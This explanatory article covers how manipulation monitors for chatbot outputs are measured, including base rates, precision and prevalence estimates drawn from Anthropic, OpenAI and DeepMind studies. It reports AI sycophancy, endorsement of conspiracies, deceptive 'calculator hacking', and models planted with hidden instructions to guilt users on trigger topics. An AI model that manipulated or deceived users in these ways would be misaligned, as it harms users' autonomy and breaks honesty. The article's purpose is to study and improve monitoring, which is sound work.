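# Operating manipulation monitors when harmful persuasion is rare in deployment traffic

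## What does a manipulation monitor do, and how are its errors counted?

A manipulation monitor is a classifier that checks what a large language model writes to its users and flags cases where the model appears to be manipulating them. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about money, health, politics and relationships, and the answers can change what people believe and do. Most of that influence is harmless or welcome, but some may not be. No company can have staff read every conversation, so software has to screen them first.

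Any such monitor flags some honest conversations and misses some manipulative ones. Engineers, psychologists who study how people detect faint signals, and doctors who screen healthy people for disease all measure these errors with the same few rates, but they call the rates by different names. People easily confuse the rates with one another. This matters a good deal when manipulation is rare, because a monitor can catch nine in ten manipulative conversations even though most of the conversations it flags are honest.

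### What counts as manipulation

Counting a monitor's errors requires first deciding what it should have flagged. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or mental shortcut, or by misrepresenting the facts so that the person cannot weigh them properly. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and open goals, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

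On this account, deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. Manipulation can also happen without false statements, as when a chatbot uses a lonely user's guilt to keep her talking. Coercion falls outside the definition because it forcibly removes a person's options without interfering with their reasoning about them.

Manipulation differs from honest persuasion in how the influence works, which is much harder for a classifier to detect than tone or topic. For example, a blunt warning that untreated diabetes can cause blindness appeals to fear, but it is also true and relevant. Benign cases like this, which resemble manipulation, are called hard negatives.

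Akbulut and colleagues used eight cues in the model's replies as a measurable proxy for manipulation: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They chose these after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The list omits flattery, for example, so a model that manipulated people only by flattering them would score zero.

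In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) draw the boundary differently. Their ten categories of "hidden intentions" include emotional manipulation and undisclosed product promotion, but also strategic vagueness, overcautious refusals and insecure computer code. A needless refusal could count as a positive case under their scheme but would not under DeepMind's. Monitors built on the two lists could therefore report quite different amounts of manipulation in the same traffic, even if both worked as designed.

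### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. In their account, every act of manipulation involves process harm, because the attempt itself fails to respect the person's ability to decide for herself. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt also changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against her interests.

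Transcripts give a monitor evidence mainly about the process, not the outcome. To measure outcomes, the DeepMind team recorded participants' beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, gave them chances to commit money, and compared them with a group that had read static information cards instead of talking to the model. A monitor in deployment has no earlier measurement or comparison group, and it cannot follow the user after the conversation. If she writes that the chatbot has convinced her, that is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether she would have made the same choice anyway or whether the choice was bad for her.

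In DeepMind's experiments, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A correct flag is therefore good evidence of attempted manipulation, but much weaker evidence that anyone was harmed.

European Union law puts more weight on consequences. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the provider need not intend that harm, and lawful advertising is not in itself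 manipulation. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still listed it after amendments in July 2026 added further prohibitions. Developers can also use the separate, voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models and names harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks. It defines this risk in terms of strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews'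 *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release, but the chapter lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs only as one example of a suitable safeguard, so a company could choose others. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed how evidence from real use could support monitoring after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A flag on one conversation does not settle whether Article 5 or the Code's definition applies. Article 5 depends on significant harm, which the transcript may not show, and the Code's definition concerns large populations or powerful individuals.

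### From a conversation to a flag

In an invented case, a customer of a savings app asks its chatbot whether to move £5,000 into a fund. The chatbot replies that the fund would suit her and that people who hesitated last time regretted it. It also says the offer closes tonight, when there is no deadline.

The monitor takes as input the chatbot's latest reply, the whole conversation, or the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces text. From this input it computes a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score marks a more suspicious case. The score need not be a probability, so 0.83 doesn't necessarily mean that 83% of conversations with that score are manipulative.

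The operator has set a threshold of 0.70, so the monitor flags the conversation. With a threshold of 0.90, it would not have flagged the conversation, even though the chatbot's reply and the monitor's score would have been the same. By setting the threshold, the operator decides how much suspicion is enough for a flag.

Several things can follow a flag:

- The system logs the conversation, and the customer notices nothing.
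- A human reviewer reads it and confirms or dismisses the flag.
- The system blocks the reply or has the model write a new one. For this the monitor has to finish before the customer sees the text.
- The developer adds the conversation to the data for retraining the model. False alarms do lasting damage here if nobody removes them, because they can train the model out of honest bluntness.

In the example, the monitor flagged a false deadline, but nothing in the text shows that the deadline is false. If the offer had really closed that night, the same sentence would have been useful information. A monitor without access to the facts about the fund has to judge both cases alike.

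Developers build monitors in three main ways. One is to prompt a language model to act as a judge, with a definition of manipulation and perhaps some examples. Akbulut and colleagues did this and checked their judge against human annotations of 499 model replies from 271 conversations. Such a judge can take context into account, and developers can easily change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt, but it requires another model call for each case.

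A trained text classifier costs less to run. It learns from labelled examples, often after other software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Srivastav and colleagues tested these classifiers and found that they often flagged benign replies that merely shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

The third type is the probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations. Running a probe takes little extra computation, since the model has already done most of it, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. A probe may pick up information that doesn't appear in the text. The examples its developers trained it on determine whether it detects manipulation or just emotional subject matter.

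### What is one case?

All three types produce scores and flags, and the same arithmetic applies to them. The first step is to decide what counts as one case, which published figures sometimes leave unclear. Akbulut and colleagues count model responses, dividing the number that contain at least one cue by the total. In the same paper, a chart of cue types divides by the total number of cues instead. A reader who took the chart's figure for appeals to fear as a share of all responses would badly overestimate how many responses contain them.

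A rate can change by a factor of ten or more depending on whether it is counted per message, per conversation or per user. Suppose that in one week 200 users each have five conversations with a chatbot, and each conversation contains ten messages from the model. Ten of these conversations, each with a different user, contain exactly one manipulative message. The monitor scores each message separately and has a 1% chance of falsely flagging a benign one.

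| Unit | Cases | Manipulative cases | Prevalence | Chance of a false alarm on a benign case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| User per week | 200 | 10 | 5% | 39.5% |

The last column is calculated from the chance that a benign case triggers no false alarms. For a conversation of ten messages, that chance is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. For a user with fifty messages, it is 60.5%, which leaves 39.5%. The calculation assumes that false alarms on different messages are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because a conversation tends to stay on one topic and in one tone, so the true figures for conversations and users would be lower, though not below the 1% for a single message.

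Depending on the unit counted, "a false-positive rate of 1%" could describe a monitor that rarely raises false alarms or one that wrongly flags more than a third of innocent users every week. The unit also affects which cases can be counted. A chatbot might apply mild pressure in each of ten messages. A reviewer would not call any single message manipulative, but the conversation as a whole plainly is. The European Commission's recital similarly includes harms that build up over time. Counting by message would miss such a case even if the monitor judged every message correctly.

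### Reading the rates off a table

The next example uses the conversation as its unit and has 10,000 of them, again with invented numbers. Careful human reviewers have read every conversation and judged 100 to be manipulative. Their judgement is the reference label, which is treated as the truth when scoring a monitor. The monitor has also classified all 10,000, and the two sets of verdicts combine as follows.

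| | Manipulative | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five rates come straight from this table.

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all conversations that are manipulative: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of manipulative conversations that the monitor flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall. The other ten conversations are misses.
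- The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that the monitor flags: 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Medical papers more often give specificity, which is one minus this rate, here 95%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 90 out of 585, or about 15%. In medicine this is the positive predictive value.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly: 585 out of 10,000, or 5.85%.

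Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated within a column of the table. Sensitivity is the share of manipulative conversations that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-manipulative conversations that it flags. Precision is calculated within the top row and is the share of flagged conversations that are manipulative, which is what a reviewer with a queue of flags wants to know. The most common mistake is to read a false-positive rate of 5% as meaning that 5% of flags are false. In this table, 495 of the 585 flags are false, or 85%.

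A company running a monitor can fill in only part of the table. It knows the totals on the right because it can count its traffic and its flags. If reviewers read all 585 flagged conversations, it also learns that 90 are true positives and 495 are false positives, which gives the precision. It can then closely estimate the false-positive rate by dividing 495 by all 10,000 conversations instead of the 9,900 benign ones, since almost all traffic is benign. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because the ten misses are among the 9,415 conversations that the monitor passed, which nobody has had a reason to read.

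Even if reviewers had time to read every conversation, the columns would only be as accurate as their judgments. Suppose they recognised all 100 manipulative conversations but misjudged 1% of the benign ones. They would add 99 benign conversations to the manipulative column, and the measured prevalence would be almost double the real one.

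## How rare is manipulation in real conversations?

Anthropic and OpenAI have run classifiers over large samples of their own traffic and published how often certain worrying patterns turn up. None of these figures measures manipulation itself. The closest ones suggest that severe cases of any one kind make up less than one in a thousand conversations, though milder cases are much more common, especially when people discuss their relationships. When a pattern is this rare, false positives could account for most of the conversations the classifiers flag, even if the error rate is low.

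### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model first discarded conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 (7.35%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

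Three of the scales measure what the authors call disempowerment potential, the potential for a conversation to leave users with false beliefs (reality distortion), value judgements that aren't really their own (value judgement distortion), or actions that don't fit their values (action distortion). In one example of moderate reality distortion potential, a user hears clicking from his television and the chatbot agrees that his neighbour could be spying on him through it. In a severe example, the chatbot endorses a user's belief in a global conspiracy for more than fifty messages and praises his ability to spot patterns.

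In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The paper reports a rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion, or about 1 in 1,300. Including moderate and mild cases raises the rate to about 1 in 46, nearly thirty times as high. The prevalence of cases a monitor should catch therefore depends heavily on the minimum severity the operator wants flagged.

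The rate also depends on what people are talking about. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5% for relationships in Anthropic's chart), and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the rate was below 1%. Prevalence could therefore differ by a factor of ten between a companion app and a coding assistant that run on the same model. For the savings app in the earlier example, the nearest figure is probably the 1.2% for business and finance in Anthropic's chart.

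Some of the difference between topics could come from the classifier. Conversations about a break-up contain more emotional language and more requests for a verdict than conversations about code, so they may produce more false alarms. All these figures describe a single week, in a year when the rates showed signs of rising.

### How much of this is manipulation?

Disempowerment potential overlaps with manipulation but is not the same thing. A chatbot that invents facts to talk someone into a decision would count as both. However, Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, while Sharma and colleagues' scales can apply even when the model isn't trying to change anyone's mind.

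Conversations that scored high for distortion potential often didn't involve manipulation by Claude. The most common mechanism behind reality distortion potential was sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Outright fabrication was rare. Anthropic writes that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and ready-made messages and usually accept them with little resistance. A user who has Claude write every text to her boyfriend may score high for action distortion potential even if Claude only did what she asked, and a reviewer looking for manipulation would probably dismiss that case. In some of these conversations Claude also supplied tactics for manipulating a romantic interest. That target is outside the conversation, so a monitor meant to protect users might reasonably ignore it.

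The scales could also miss manipulation. A chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty about logging off might state no falsehoods, pass no moral judgement and make no decision for her. It could score low on all three scales while using one of the eight cues on DeepMind's list.

The 0.076% figure could therefore overstate or understate how common severe manipulation is, even if Opus 4.5 rated every conversation correctly. It is more useful as a rough indication of scale.

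### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains estimates for three groups of warning signs, each counted in two ways.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

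The rates per user are three to seven times the rates per message, and one would expect higher rates when counting users instead of messages. The definitions in the second row also differ slightly, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

These numbers describe the state of users, not manipulation by the model. Someone may show signs of mania in a conversation where ChatGPT responds well, and a chatbot can manipulate a person who shows no distress. The numbers still help estimate how many people might be especially easy to influence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) adds no new rates but reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 0.15% of them still showed heightened attachment, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

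OpenAI warns that because these conversations are rare, even small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the numbers. In a footnote, it compares the task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It does not publish the classifiers' error rates alongside the estimates, so readers can't work out how many of the counted users and messages are false positives.

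### Newer estimates of what models do

More recent figures measure the model's behaviour instead of the user's condition, which is closer to what a manipulation monitor is meant to detect. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to grade replies in ChatGPT traffic for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 Thinking broke OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance 32.1 times per 100,000 replies, up from 12.6 for the previous model. These rules cover unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Violations involving users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania were rarer, at 5.2 per 100,000.

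Another of the 20 categories, "calculator hacking", is plainly deceptive. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. It misleads the user about where an answer came from, but it probably doesn't change many decisions.

The rate for emotional reliance, 0.032% of replies, is almost the same as OpenAI's earlier figure of 0.03% of messages showing emotional attachment. The match means little, because the first figure counts replies that broke a rule and the second counts messages that suggest the user is emotionally attached. The newer sample also leaves out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, the true rates across all of ChatGPT could be higher.

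Williams and colleagues mainly wanted to forecast these rates before a model's release, by having the new model respond to recent real conversations. For emotional reliance, they forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000, about a third of what they later measured. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A very harmful kind of manipulation could easily be rarer than that.

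Test sets can't replace live traffic for measuring how rare manipulation is. In the emotional-reliance test that OpenAI reported in October 2025, the August version of its default model gave disallowed replies in 49% of cases. That is about 1,500 times the rate that Williams and colleagues later found in real use, though for a different model. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

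Anthropic's newest estimate, from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), concerns sycophancy. Researchers sampled a million conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of those conversations; the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The 9% comes to about 3,400 conversations, or 0.5% of the filtered sample. Sycophancy is the model's own behaviour, but agreeing too readily with someone is not always an attempt to influence them.

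Anthropic checked only a small subset of the classifier's verdicts by hand. In 2026, the company learned why such checks matter when it let three outside research groups study Claude traffic through its privacy-preserving tool. The groups first tested their classifier questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there sorted real Claude conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the totals.

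### Correcting a flag rate for the monitor's errors

Every estimate above is a flag rate. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra converts the flag rate into an estimate of true prevalence.

Flags come from two groups. Truly positive cases make up a share p of the traffic, and the monitor flags them at a rate equal to its sensitivity. Benign cases make up the remaining 1 − p, and it flags them at the false-positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. So:

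flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

flag rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula gives the correct prevalence for the invented table of 10,000 conversations in the previous section. The monitor there flagged 5.85% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The numerator is 0.0585 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.0085, and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. Dividing them gives 0.01, which is the true prevalence of 1%.

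The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate. When the two rates are close, the numerator is near zero, so a slight change in the assumed false-positive rate greatly changes the estimate. If the estimate is negative, either at least one input is wrong for that traffic or chance has produced unusually few flags.

### Could false alarms explain the severe cases?

Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations flagged for severe reality distortion potential. Opus 4.5 rated only the 110,233 conversations that the screening model passed to it, and it flagged about 1.03% of them. A false-positive rate of 1% among those conversations would produce about 1,100 severe ratings even if none were severe.

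The table below applies the correction for several possible false-positive rates, assuming that Opus 4.5 recognised 90% of the truly severe cases it was given. It leaves out any severe cases that the screening model had already discarded.

| Assumed false-positive rate | True severe cases | Share of all conversations | Precision of the severe ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,270 | 0.084% | 100% |
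| 0.1% | 1,140 | 0.076% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 660 | 0.044% | 52% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.003% | 3% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, false alarms and misses almost cancel out, so the published figure is about right. At 1%, the published figure is nearly thirty times too high. The assumed sensitivity matters much less. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 50% raises the estimate from 0.044% to 0.079%.

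The paper's validation can't establish which row is closest to the truth. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales: the three kinds of disempowerment potential and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 matched the human exactly on 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level on 96%. The conversations came from those that users had chosen to rate, and included extra severe cases so that there would be some to test. That sample is suitable for checking whether the classifier recognises severe cases, but 50 conversations are too few to reveal a false-positive rate of around 1%. Even if none of them had been severe, a 1% rate would have produced an average of only 0.5 false alarms.

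One-level rating errors could have inflated the severe count. The classifier was off by one level in 22% of the validation ratings. In the main sample, Opus 4.5 rated about 7,200 conversations as moderate or severe for reality distortion potential, 16% of them severe. If all 7,200 were really moderate and the classifier rated 16% of them one level too high, that would account for every severe rating. The published totals don't show how often the validation errors were overratings, and errors in the enriched sample may not be typical. Still, a one-level error seems more likely than Opus 4.5 mistaking an ordinary conversation for a severe one.

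In that case the severe conversations would still be worrying, but less so than the label implies. The combined figure for moderate and severe cases is also much more reliable. These cases make up 6.5% of the conversations Opus 4.5 rated, so a 1% false-positive rate would explain only about one in seven of them.

The human labels are uncertain too. When OpenAI had mental health clinicians judge whether its model's replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A classifier that perfectly matched one expert's labels might therefore still disagree with another expert's in many cases.

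### What a small number of detections proves

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualised" distortion, where the conversation contains signs that the user adopted a false belief or acted on the chatbot's advice in a way that didn't fit her values. For example, a user might send a message that Claude wrote and then say she regrets it. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may not come back to tell the chatbot.

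They had too few examples to validate these classifiers properly, so they adjusted the prompts until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of positive cases from user feedback data. They argued that the false-positive rate was probably low, because a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections in the larger dataset.

False alarms can't outnumber detections, so a small number of detections does limit the false-positive rate, but the limit depends on how many conversations the classifier read. The main study ran these classifiers only on conversations already rated moderate or severe. For reality distortion, there were about 720 detections among roughly 7,200 conversations, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 10%. For action distortion, there were about 270 detections among roughly 13,200 conversations, so the rate could be as high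 as 2%.

A low ceiling also doesn't show that the detections are correct. If no user in the sample had actually adopted a false belief, a classifier with a 10% false-positive rate would still have reported about 720 who had, and that number would look just as reassuringly small. The few confirmed examples show that the classifier can recognise real cases, but the authors had used those examples to adjust its prompts.

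Better evidence comes from a language model's summaries of groups of similar conversations. Some describe very specific behaviour that ordinary conversations would be unlikely to produce by chance, such as Claude answering "CONFIRMED" to claims of organised stalking. But the summaries also revealed a systematic error in one scale, which was meant to identify users who treated Claude as an authority over them but also picked up conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master". The authors say that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations, and that their results should not be taken as precise estimates.

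## Why can an accurate monitor raise mostly false alarms?

The precision of a monitor's flags depends on its sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the prevalence of manipulation in the traffic. When manipulation becomes rarer, the monitor catches fewer manipulative conversations but wrongly flags about as many benign ones as before. A larger share of its flags is therefore false, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

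### From error rates to precision

The exact relationship comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. With p again standing for prevalence, it divides the correct flags by all flags, correct and false:

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

The calculation is simpler with odds, which compare the number of manipulative cases with the number of benign ones. A prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing correct flags by false alarms gives:

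odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The likelihood ratio of a flag is how many times more probable a flag is for a manipulative case than for a benign one. It equals sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90% / 5% = 18 for the invented table of 10,000 conversations in the first section. A flag therefore raises the odds that a conversation is manipulative from 1:99 to 18:99, so 18 of every 117 flags are correct, or about 15%.

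A flag from that monitor multiplies the odds that a conversation is manipulative by 18, at any prevalence. If half of all conversations were manipulative, about 95% of its flags would be correct. If one in a thousand were, the odds after a flag would be 18 to 999, so fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. The likelihood ratio would have to be 999 for half the flags to be correct at that prevalence. Because sensitivity can't exceed 100%, this would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or lower.

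### How well do prompted judges detect manipulation?

Srivastav and colleagues measured these error rates for language models prompted to act as judges. Their categories of hidden intention include the five mentioned earlier, as well as false claims of expertise, invented consensus, political slant, mirroring a user's beliefs, and disinformation.

The researchers generated 4,000 prompts with ChatGPT, 400 per category, and had two small models answer them. Hidden instructions made the models show the unwanted behaviour only on certain topics. In the emotional manipulation category, the models made upset users feel guilty when they wrote about food and otherwise behaved normally. About half of the replies in each category contained the behaviour, which was always open and complete within one reply.

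Each judge read a prompt and its reply and gave a yes-or-no verdict. In one setting, the judge received a description of the category to look for. In another, it received definitions of all ten categories at once. In the hardest setting, it had to look for manipulation in general, without any category definitions. The table gives average sensitivity, then the average false-positive rate.

| Judge | One category described | All ten defined | No categories defined |
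|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88%, 10% | 91%, 29% | 80%, 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82%, 11% | 82%, 21% | 73%, 10% |
| o3 | 78%, 10% | 67%, 13% | 48%, 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93%, 15% | not tested | 98%, 66% |

When no categories were defined, Claude Opus 4 caught almost all of the manipulative replies, but it also flagged two thirds of the benign ones, including 91% of those in the emotional manipulation category. OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies.

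Results varied widely between categories. When GPT-4.1 had a description of the category, it raised no false alarms for invented consensus but flagged 34% of the benign replies in the insecure code category. For emotional manipulation, its sensitivity of 84% and false-positive rate of 10% were close to its averages.

Srivastav and colleagues also trained a separate embedding-based classifier for each category. These classifiers were very accurate on new examples about their training topics. They did far worse when the same behaviour appeared in a new context, for example when a classifier trained on needless refusals to discuss pizza had to recognise needless refusals to discuss plants. In several categories the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1, fell below 0.15. The classifiers had mostly learned to recognise the topic. A monitor's error rates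 could change similarly between a test set and deployment.

### One million conversations

GPT-4.1, when given a description of the category, is a fairly favourable case. Its true positive rate is 88% and its false positive rate is 10%, so its likelihood ratio is 8.8. If those rates held in deployment, its precision would depend on prevalence as follows.

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
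| 10% | 49% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Suppose GPT-4.1 screens a million conversations, of which 0.1% are manipulative, close to the rate Sharma and colleagues reported for severe reality distortion potential. It would flag 880 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations, but also 99,900 of the 999,000 benign ones. Reviewers would have to read about 114 false alarms for every manipulative conversation it flagged.

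Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision. Catching all 1,000 manipulative conversations would raise it from 0.87% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it. Half the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of the rate Srivastav and colleagues measured.

The example is also generous because it assumes the operator knows which category to look for. A company worried about all ten categories could run ten separate prompts on each conversation. If each prompt wrongly flagged 10% of benign conversations, and these errors were independent, 65% of benign conversations would receive at least one flag. The true figure would probably be lower, since a prompt about insecure code should rarely flag a conversation about a break-up.

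Srivastav and colleagues did similar calculations, which they call stress tests. They applied Bayes' rule to the error rates from the balanced test rather than running the judges on new data with fewer manipulative cases. For needless refusals, GPT-4.1 had 82% precision in the balanced test, which would fall to about 18% at 5% prevalence. For judges working without category definitions, they calculated precision at prevalences of 10%, 1% and 0.1% and compared it with the share of cases each judge missed. Most judges had low precision at the lower prevalences, and many also missed a large share of the manipulative replies.

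A perfect result on a small test doesn't rule out mostly false alarms in deployment. GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms for invented consensus, so the formula gives it a precision of 100% at any prevalence, but the test had only 200 benign replies in that category. A judge with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 200 replies, and its precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would be only about 6%. Showing with similar confidence that a judge's false-positive rate is below 0.09% would require about 3,400 benign replies with no false alarms.

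### Doctors and computer security

Doctors face the same calculation when a patient tests positive. In the classic breast cancer problem, as given in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 1% of the women screened have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, almost the same as the precision of GPT-4.1's flags at a prevalence of 1%.

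*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that when such problems use percentages, clinicians often confuse a test's precision with its sensitivity and answer correctly only about 10% of the time. Psychologists use the term "base-rate neglect" for failing to account for prevalence.

Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered incorrectly. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. Both groups' average scores were negative, meaning confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The study was small and recruited its physicians from just two hospitals, but its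 results fit decades of earlier findings. In one study that Hefter and colleagues review, 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a breast cancer problem wrong.

People make fewer errors of interpretation when they see counts instead of percentages. "Of 100,780 flagged conversations, 880 are manipulative" is harder to misread than "the monitor has a sensitivity of 88% and a false-positive rate of 10%". Operators could report their monitors' results this way, although Hefter and colleagues note that using counts does not eliminate these errors.

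*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the calculation to software that detects computer break-ins. It assumes a small network that records a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those entries would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

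Axelsson concluded that how well a detector suppresses false alarms limits its usefulness more than how well it recognises intrusions. He also worried that staff would learn to ignore the alarms. Studies of plant operators suggested that people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, but nobody had yet tested this for intrusion detection.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

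Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. At a prevalence of 0.1%, GPT-4.1 given a description of the category would be 90% accurate. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, so choosing the most accurate monitor could mean choosing one that catches no manipulation.

F1 doesn't count benign cases that the monitor correctly passes, so a monitor that never flags anything can't score well. But F1 depends on precision, and therefore on prevalence. In the balanced test, GPT-4.1 with the category description had an F1 of 0.89. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.02.

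F1 scores from balanced tests can also rank monitors in the wrong order when manipulation is rare. The next table compares the judges that had no category definitions. Its precision figures are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded averages above.

| Judge | F1 in the balanced test | Precision at 1% prevalence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 4% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 7% | 73% |
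| Claude Opus 4 | 0.75 | 1.5% | 98% |
| o3 | 0.57 | 14% | 48% |

o3 clearly has the lowest F1 of the judges, yet its flags would be the most reliable. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 have the same F1, although Opus wrongly flags more than six times as many benign replies. Defining all ten categories raised GPT-4.1's F1 from 0.77 to 0.83 but would lower its precision at 1% prevalence from about 4% to 3%, because the false-positive rate rose proportionally more than sensitivity.

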